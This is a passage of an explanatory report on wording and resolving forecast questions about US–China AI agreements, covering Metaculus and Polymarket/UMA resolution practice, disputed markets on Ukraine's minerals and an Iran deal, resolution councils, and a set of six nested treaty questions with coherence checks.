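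| An AI treaty is in force | No, for this treaty | It has two of the five ratifications it needs |
| An AI treaty covers frontier models | Yes after release, mostly no before | The definition of AI includes them, but Article 3 exempts most research |
| An AI treaty limits AI development | No | It contains no cap, ban or licence for building AI |
| An AI treaty includes the United States and China | No | China has not joined and cannot sign |

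Adding "binding" makes the second wording harder to judge. "The United States has signed a binding AI treaty" is true if "binding" describes the kind of document, but misleading if readers think it means the United States is bound.

The third verdict could change within months if just three small states ratify the convention. A forecaster who gives a low probability to "a binding AI treaty in force by the end of 2028" because the great powers distrust each other may be mistaken, since the convention can enter into force without any action by the United States or China. China's treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which needs three ratifications in all, might even enter into force first.

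Whether the convention covers frontier models depends on what "covers" means. It applies to a ministry's use of a chatbot but to almost none of the training behind it. If a question asks whether a treaty places duties on the developers of frontier models, the fairest answer is that this one leaves that decision to each party. The EU is the only party with a detailed public answer.

The fifth verdict, that the convention does not limit AI development, is the clearest. A party could ban a use of AI after the assessment that Article 16 requires, but the ban would be that party's own decision and would apply only to that use, not to development. The convention would limit development only if its parties added a protocol that did so.

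China could in theory join, but only after the convention enters into force and every party agrees to invite it. The preamble's language about shared democratic values seems designed to exclude China's government. The United States would also have to ratify, so a question that requires both countries is very unlikely to resolve as yes because of this convention, and forecasters can safely treat it as a question about some other treaty.

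## Writing and resolving forecast questions about AI agreements

Whether the Council of Europe's AI convention qualifies depends on which of six wordings a question uses, so the question writer has to choose the wording carefully. The writer also has to choose who will resolve the question and what evidence they may use, because even a precise question can resolve wrongly if a careless resolver trusts a bad source.

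### Who settles a question

Metaculus administrators follow the text of the resolution criteria, which overrides the background section if the two conflict. If nobody can establish what happened, they resolve the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question does not fit them, they annul it. For example, they might annul a question on whether the United States or China will ratify a treaty first if both ratify it on the same day. Forecasters receive no score in either case. If a named source disappears, administrators try to find an equivalent unless the question forbids this. They can also correct a wrong resolution.

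On Polymarket, a user proposes an outcome to UMA, the outside system that settles the site's markets, and puts up a bond. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the outcome stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote, which takes another 48 to 96 hours. Each token carries a vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. This penalty encourages voters to take care, but also to vote for the outcome they expect to win.

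Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found that traders disputed only 558 of about 140,000 events on Polymarket, but the disputed events had a combined trading volume of $972 million. When they asked AI models to predict disputes from a market's rules, the best model was right 57% of the time on a sample where guessing would score 50%. They concluded that disputes come mainly from uncertain facts, conflicting reports and late confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules matters little.

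The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the wording may have caused the trouble even though the models could not spot it in advance. The paper's example is a market with over $200 million in volume on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. Everyone could see the dark jacket he wore to a NATO summit, but traders disagreed about whether it was part of a "suit". Wording often looks clear until something happens that its writer did not imagine. A writer can find some of these cases by trying a draft question on past events, such as the US–China summits of 2026.

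### Which source should prevail

| Source | What it can show | Usual speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositary's record | Signature, ratification, entry into force | Days | Exists only for treaties that have a depositary |
| UN registration | That a state regards a text as a treaty in force | Months or longer | Late and incomplete |
| Texts from both governments | What each says it agreed to | Hours to days | Either side can leave things out |
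| Press consensus | That an announcement took place | Hours | Many reports may share one source |

The depositary's record should prevail for any question about a stage of the treaty process. For example, the Council of Europe's monthly list and the Dutch Treaty Database both give 27 January 2026 as the date Armenia signed the AI convention.

The UN treaty register is updated too slowly to be the main source. States register treaties after they enter into force, so the register cannot be used to resolve a question about signature. In its case against Bahrain, Qatar relied on minutes that it had registered about six months after the ministers signed them. A US–China treaty that entered into force in November 2030 might not appear in the register by a deadline at the end of that year.

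For agreements without a depositary, the best evidence is a matching text from each government, but matching phrases are not always enough. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Question writers should therefore ask whether both texts describe the same action, such as opening a channel by a certain date.

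News reports are fast, but counting them can mislead. On 26 September 2026 the website ChinaTechNews posted *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), which still contained an invitation to sign up for the Manila Times' newsletters. Anyone counting both sites would have counted one story twice. The story also reported that Beijing had not immediately commented, although the Associated Press had covered the Chinese statement almost five hours before ChinaTechNews posted the story. Half an hour after that post, the website published *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quoted both governments.

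Using a single authoritative source also carries the risk that someone will tamper with it. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that someone added a false Russian advance to a map of the front line just as a market that relied on the map was resolving. Waiting a week or two before resolving a question would give the publisher time to correct such an entry.

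According to Polymarket Guide, resolvers sometimes wait for a formal entry in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, even when nobody expects the entry to change anything. Critics say this encourages traders to raise disputes over technicalities. A two-week delay matters little, though, for a question that runs until 2030.

Question writers should also distinguish the date of an event from the date when evidence of it is published. In June 2026, Polymarket traders disputed whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin before 31 May. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), some argued that it had, but the company's filing revealed the sale only after the deadline, and the market resolved as no. A treaty signed on 30 December and published on 4 January could cause a similar dispute. The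 criteria should specify how long after the deadline evidence can still count.

### Accords with no official record

Some web pages describe a US–China accord on AI from January 2026. Neither government is known to have published such an accord, and accounts from people who follow the subject make one unlikely. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official AI dialogue between the two countries had taken place in May 2024. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

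These accounts do not strictly rule out an accord, because leaders can reach one without a dialogue between officials. But a Tsinghua specialist writing about US–China cooperation on AI eight months later would probably have mentioned an accord.

A question can guard against invented accords by resolving as yes only if the resolver can find the agreement in a depositary's record or on an official website of each government. News reports can help the resolver find the text but cannot replace it. This rule would also have prevented a yes resolution based on the false reports that the Council of Europe's convention was in force. A real but unpublished agreement would count as a no, which is acceptable if the question asks about public commitments.

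Manifold's question *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* comes close to this rule. It names four official websites and, in a dispute, accepts confirmation from two major news agencies. It also requires endorsement by "cabinet-level officials or their direct deputies". Read literally, this could exclude a statement endorsed only by the two presidents. The writer probably did not intend this, and one more sentence would fix it.

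### The dispute over Ukraine's minerals

In early 2025, the Trump administration wanted access to Ukraine's minerals, partly in return for US support in the war with Russia. Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine would agree, and Struct's *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April* reproduces the rules. The market would resolve as yes if, between 2 February and 31 March, the two countries agreed to "any deal" explicitly involving Ukrainian rare earths. An announcement would be enough, even if the deal never took effect. The resolution source was official information from the two governments.

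Ukraine's prime minister announced on 26 February that the two sides had finalised a text. Two days later Trump and Zelensky argued in front of reporters at the White House, and nobody signed the text. The governments were still negotiating in late March when a user proposed resolving the market as yes.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket had clarified that it was too early to resolve the market because the countries had reached no mutual agreement. Traders challenged the proposed "yes" resolution, and the dispute went to a vote of UMA's token holders. One large holder cast a substantial number of votes for "yes", which won.

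Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It refused to refund anyone, saying "this wasn't a market failure", and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat. DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, also reported that the market had resolved as yes without an official agreement.

Both outlets put the amount at $7 million. Struct, which displays trading data, shows a total volume of $9 million and 10,221 traders. Both figures overstate what people lost on the result, because volume includes every resale of the same share.

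According to press reports at the time, the large holder had about a quarter of the votes. If that is right, other holders must have voted yes too. Some may have thought yes was correct, and others may have wanted to avoid the penalty for voting with the losing side. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News during a later dispute that token holders have a strong incentive to follow the rules, because manipulation of the system would make their tokens worthless. That incentive is weaker for a holder who has also placed a large bet, since winning it could bring in more than they would lose on their tokens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a paper on prediction markets, notes that large holders can influence outcomes.

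The question's wording gave some support for resolving it "yes", although most accounts treat the case as manipulation. The rules accepted any deal and any announcement, and a prime minister had announced a finished text. "No" was still the better answer, because the rules required both countries to agree and they had gone back to negotiating. A question that asked whether both countries had signed would have left much less room for dispute.

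Polymarket's next market required both sides to sign or formally adopt a deal by 30 April, according to the rules in Struct's *Trump x Ukraine mineral deal signed before May*. Announcements alone would not count, and neither legislature had to ratify the deal. The two governments signed on 30 April, and Ukraine's parliament ratified the deal in May. If the rules had also required ratification by 30 April, the market would have resolved to No.

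The final deal also shows how much a question's title can differ from the outcome. According to Fortune, the deal set up an investment fund that Ukraine and the United States would run equally, with three board seats each, which few people would describe as Ukraine giving Trump its rare earths.

### Why "agree" and "deal" cause trouble

"Agree" can refer to almost any step from an endorsed idea to a binding treaty, and "deal" is no clearer.

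A year after the Ukraine dispute, Polymarket had similar trouble with a market on a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran by 15 June 2026, as The Block reported. The market had over $120 million in volume. The two countries announced a memorandum of understanding that day, which included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions for later talks. More than 99% of the voting power had backed yes by 17 June, when Trump told reporters that the United States would resume bombing if he disliked the result. The rules defined such a deal as one that signalled a lasting end to hostilities, so voters had to judge how sincere and durable a promise was.

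Question writers can avoid much of this by naming acts that leave a record, such as a government publishing a text, signing it or depositing a ratification. If they use "agree" in a question about AI, they should define it as one of these acts.

The risk of a wrong resolution matters most for unlikely events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of a US–China treaty limiting AI by the deadline, and a 5% chance that the resolver will wrongly decide there is a treaty if there isn't one. The chance of a yes resolution is then about 7% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05). More than two-thirds of that comes from the risk of a mistake, so it greatly overstates the chance of a treaty.

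### Resolution councils

Some terms need judgment however well the writer defines them, so a question can name a resolution council of one or more people. Metaculus uses councils to avoid ambiguous resolutions on questions it thinks could be in the site's top 1% by impact. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus can appoint a replacement.

A council can read a treaty's text, ask a lawyer about an unusual clause and recognise an evasion that the criteria don't cover. For example, it could decide whether a rule requiring government "consultation" before training amounts to a licence. It can also give reasons for its decisions, and its members are known. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

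A council forces forecasters to guess its opinions, and it can also be biased. Members may have published strong views on AI policy, work for a company that a treaty would restrict, or hold a bet on the outcome. If they all come from one field, they may overlook the same things. A council named in 2026 may also have entirely different members by 2030.

A council works best with a narrow job. The question writer could specify that official records settle signature and entry into force, and that three named people decide only whether a clause limits development. The members should declare their interests, stay out of the market and publish their reasons. They could include a treaty lawyer and someone who has trained large models, since the two would notice different problems in a text.

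AI models could help such a panel. Wen and colleagues gave five models web access and asked them to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA in almost 90% of cases. But UMA can be wrong, and a model that matched its every vote would also have resolved the Ukraine market as yes. Models that search the web can also find invented accords, so they need the same source rule as people.

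### Six nested questions

No single question can cover everything people mean by a binding or substantive agreement. The questions below share a deadline of the end of 2030, and each adds a condition to the one before it.

| Question | What must happen before 1 January 2031 |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China make a public joint commitment on AI in writing |
| 2 | They make the commitment in a legally binding text that both have signed |
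| 3 | The same text is in force for both countries |
| 4 | At least one duty in the text applies to the training or release of frontier models |
| 5 | At least one of those duties limits the development of frontier models |
| 6 | The text requires or protects a regular means of checking compliance with the limit |

A commitment means that both countries promise to do, or not to do, something about AI. Two separate texts count for question 1 if they describe the same promise and the governments publish them within a week of each other. Decisions by international bodies such as the UN General Assembly do not count. The second country must make its commitment on or after 1 January 2027, so the September 2026 announcements cannot settle the question before it opens.

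The words "the same text" keep the questions nested. Without them, a treaty in force on sharing test results and an unratified treaty on training caps might together seem to satisfy question 5. Accession must count as signature, because otherwise a country that joined without signing could produce a yes to question 3 and a no to question 2. The text must also be public, because a secret treaty could otherwise satisfy question 2 but not question 1.

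Question 5 needs the most definitions. Its full criteria could read as follows.

| Part | Criteria for question 5 |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a treaty that limits the development of frontier AI models be in force for both the United States and China before 1 January 2031? |
| Yes | At some time before the deadline (23:59 UTC on 31 December 2030), one published treaty is in force for both countries and contains a development limit that applies to frontier models. Other states may also be parties. |
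| Treaty | A written agreement governed by international law, whatever its title, that both countries have signed or joined by accession. The second country must have done so on or after 1 January 2027. A US executive agreement can qualify. |
| Frontier models | The five general-purpose models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index on the day the treaty enters into force for the second country. If the index no longer exists, the council names the five most capable models. A rule applies to frontier models if it would cover the building of a new model similar to any of the five. |
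| Development limit | A rule that forbids or caps the building of certain AI systems, or requires permission for it. The rule must affect something that a developer in either country did, or publicly planned to do, in the year before the second country signed or joined. Duties only to talk, report, test or get approval for release do not count. |
| Source | The depositary's record. If there is no depositary, the text and notices on official websites of both governments. News reports can help to locate these documents but cannot replace them. |
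| Conflicts | The depositary's record prevails over other sources. If there is no depositary and the governments disagree about whether the treaty is in force, the question resolves as no unless they settle the disagreement by 1 March 2031. |
| Edge cases | Provisional application does not count. A treaty and its protocol count as one text if both are in force for both countries. A treaty does not qualify if either country's reservation exempts it from the limit. Withdrawal after the conditions are met does not change a yes. |
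| Council | Three named people decide by majority whether a rule is a development limit and whether it applies to frontier models. They publish their reasons. |
| Default | No, unless documents published by 1 March 2031 show that every condition was met before the deadline. |

The default favours no. Metaculus accepts this if a question has a clear way to resolve as either yes or no. The default suits this question because a treaty in force between the two countries would be easy to document, and nobody can prove that no such treaty exists.

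### Why the probabilities cannot rise

Any event that resolves one of these questions as yes also resolves every earlier question as yes. So if P(n) is the probability that question n resolves as yes, then P(1) ≥ P(2) ≥ P(3) ≥ P(4) ≥ P(5) ≥ P(6). Two neighbouring probabilities can be equal, for instance if the countries would never accept a limit without verification.

The table shows an invented forecast that breaks the rule, with a correction.

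| Question | First forecast | Chance of a yes if the previous answer is yes | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written commitment | 70% | – | 70% |
| 2. Binding text signed | 12% | 17% | 12% |
| 3. In force for both | 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 4. Covers frontier models | 8% | 67% | 4% |
| 5. Limits development | 3% | 50% | 2% |
| 6. Has verification | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |

The first forecast gives an 8% chance that a treaty on frontier models is in force but only a 6% chance that any treaty on AI is, even though a treaty on frontier models is a treaty on AI. People make this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, because a detailed event can be easier to picture than a general one.

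Cutting the answer to question 4 from 8% to 6% would satisfy the rule, but it would imply that every AI treaty in force between the two countries would cover frontier models. It is better to estimate the chance of each step given the one before. If two-thirds of such treaties would cover frontier models, the answer to question 4 is 4% (0.06 × 0.67). The forecaster then has to reconsider questions 5 and 6 too, even though those answers already satisfied the rule. A forecaster who was more confident in the 8% could instead raise the answer to question 3.

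In a prediction market, traders can profit from such errors. At prices matching the first forecast, someone could buy yes on question 3 for 6 cents and no on question 4 for 92 cents. At least one of the two must pay a dollar, so the trader makes at least 2 cents on 98. But over the four-year wait, that is only about half a percent a year, so the error might persist.

Metaculus lets people answer only some of the questions in a group and does not force the combined forecasts to be consistent. The simple medians would be in order if everyone answered all six questions coherently, but might not be if different people answered different questions. This is another reason to be careful when comparing Metaculus' paired questions on signing a treaty and being party to one.

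A simpler nested set of questions keeps the event fixed and changes the deadline. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) groups Polymarket contracts into such "deadline ladders". The probabilities in a ladder cannot fall as the deadline gets later, because anything that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030.

A writer could also ask a conditional question about each step, such as "If both countries sign a treaty, will it enter into force?" But such questions often end without a score because the condition isn't met. In one Metaculus pair, 11 forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did not. The TikTok question resolved as yes, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and annulled the other half of the pair. With the invented numbers above, there is an 88% chance that the two countries sign nothing, in which case a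 question about what follows signature would be annulled, while the nested questions would all still resolve.

### One graded score instead of six answers

A writer could replace the set with a single question about how many of the six conditions an agreement will have met by the deadline, from zero to six. Forecasters would have only one question to update, and they would get some credit for expecting a weak agreement when others expected none. A single average would also be easy to plot over time.

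The average hides how likely the stronger agreements are, which is what people most want to know. It equals the sum of the six probabilities, so the corrected forecast gives 0.955 (0.70 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.015). Another forecaster could reach the same average by giving a written commitment a 95.5% chance and everything else zero, which would rule out the limit on AI development that the corrected forecast gives a 2% chance. An average also gives each step equal weight, although a limit on frontier training would matter far more to most people than another written promise.

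Forecasters can avoid this loss by giving a probability for every score from zero to six. The chance of a score of at least five is then the answer to question 5, and the full set of probabilities contains the same information as the six nested questions. This format also rules out incoherent answers, since no score can have a negative probability. But it is harder to read, and someone who wants to quote the chance of a development limit has to add two numbers.

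Both designs undervalue a non-binding pause. If the United States and China made a non-binding declaration to halt frontier training and let inspectors check it, the pause would satisfy question 1 but fail question 2. The question set therefore still needs a separate question on whether frontier training stops.

### Existing instruments against the six questions

The table applies the questions as of 6 December 2026, without the 2027 starting date. A no to one question means a no to all the later ones. Even if all three treaties in the table were in force for both the United States and China, none would pass question 5.

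| Instrument | Question 1 | Questions 2 to 6 | Reason for the first no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | Not legally binding |
| Lima understanding, 2024 | No | No | Affirms a principle without promising an action |
| Framework Convention | No | No | China has not joined |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | No | No | Neither country is a party |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | Recognises aims without promising an action |
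| Beijing understanding, May 2026 | No | No | No US text at the time |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | No | No | The United States has not signed |
| Washington announcements, September 2026 | Yes | No | No signed treaty |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No | No | Neither country signed |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | No | No | No text from either government |
| Decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | No | No | A decision by an international body |
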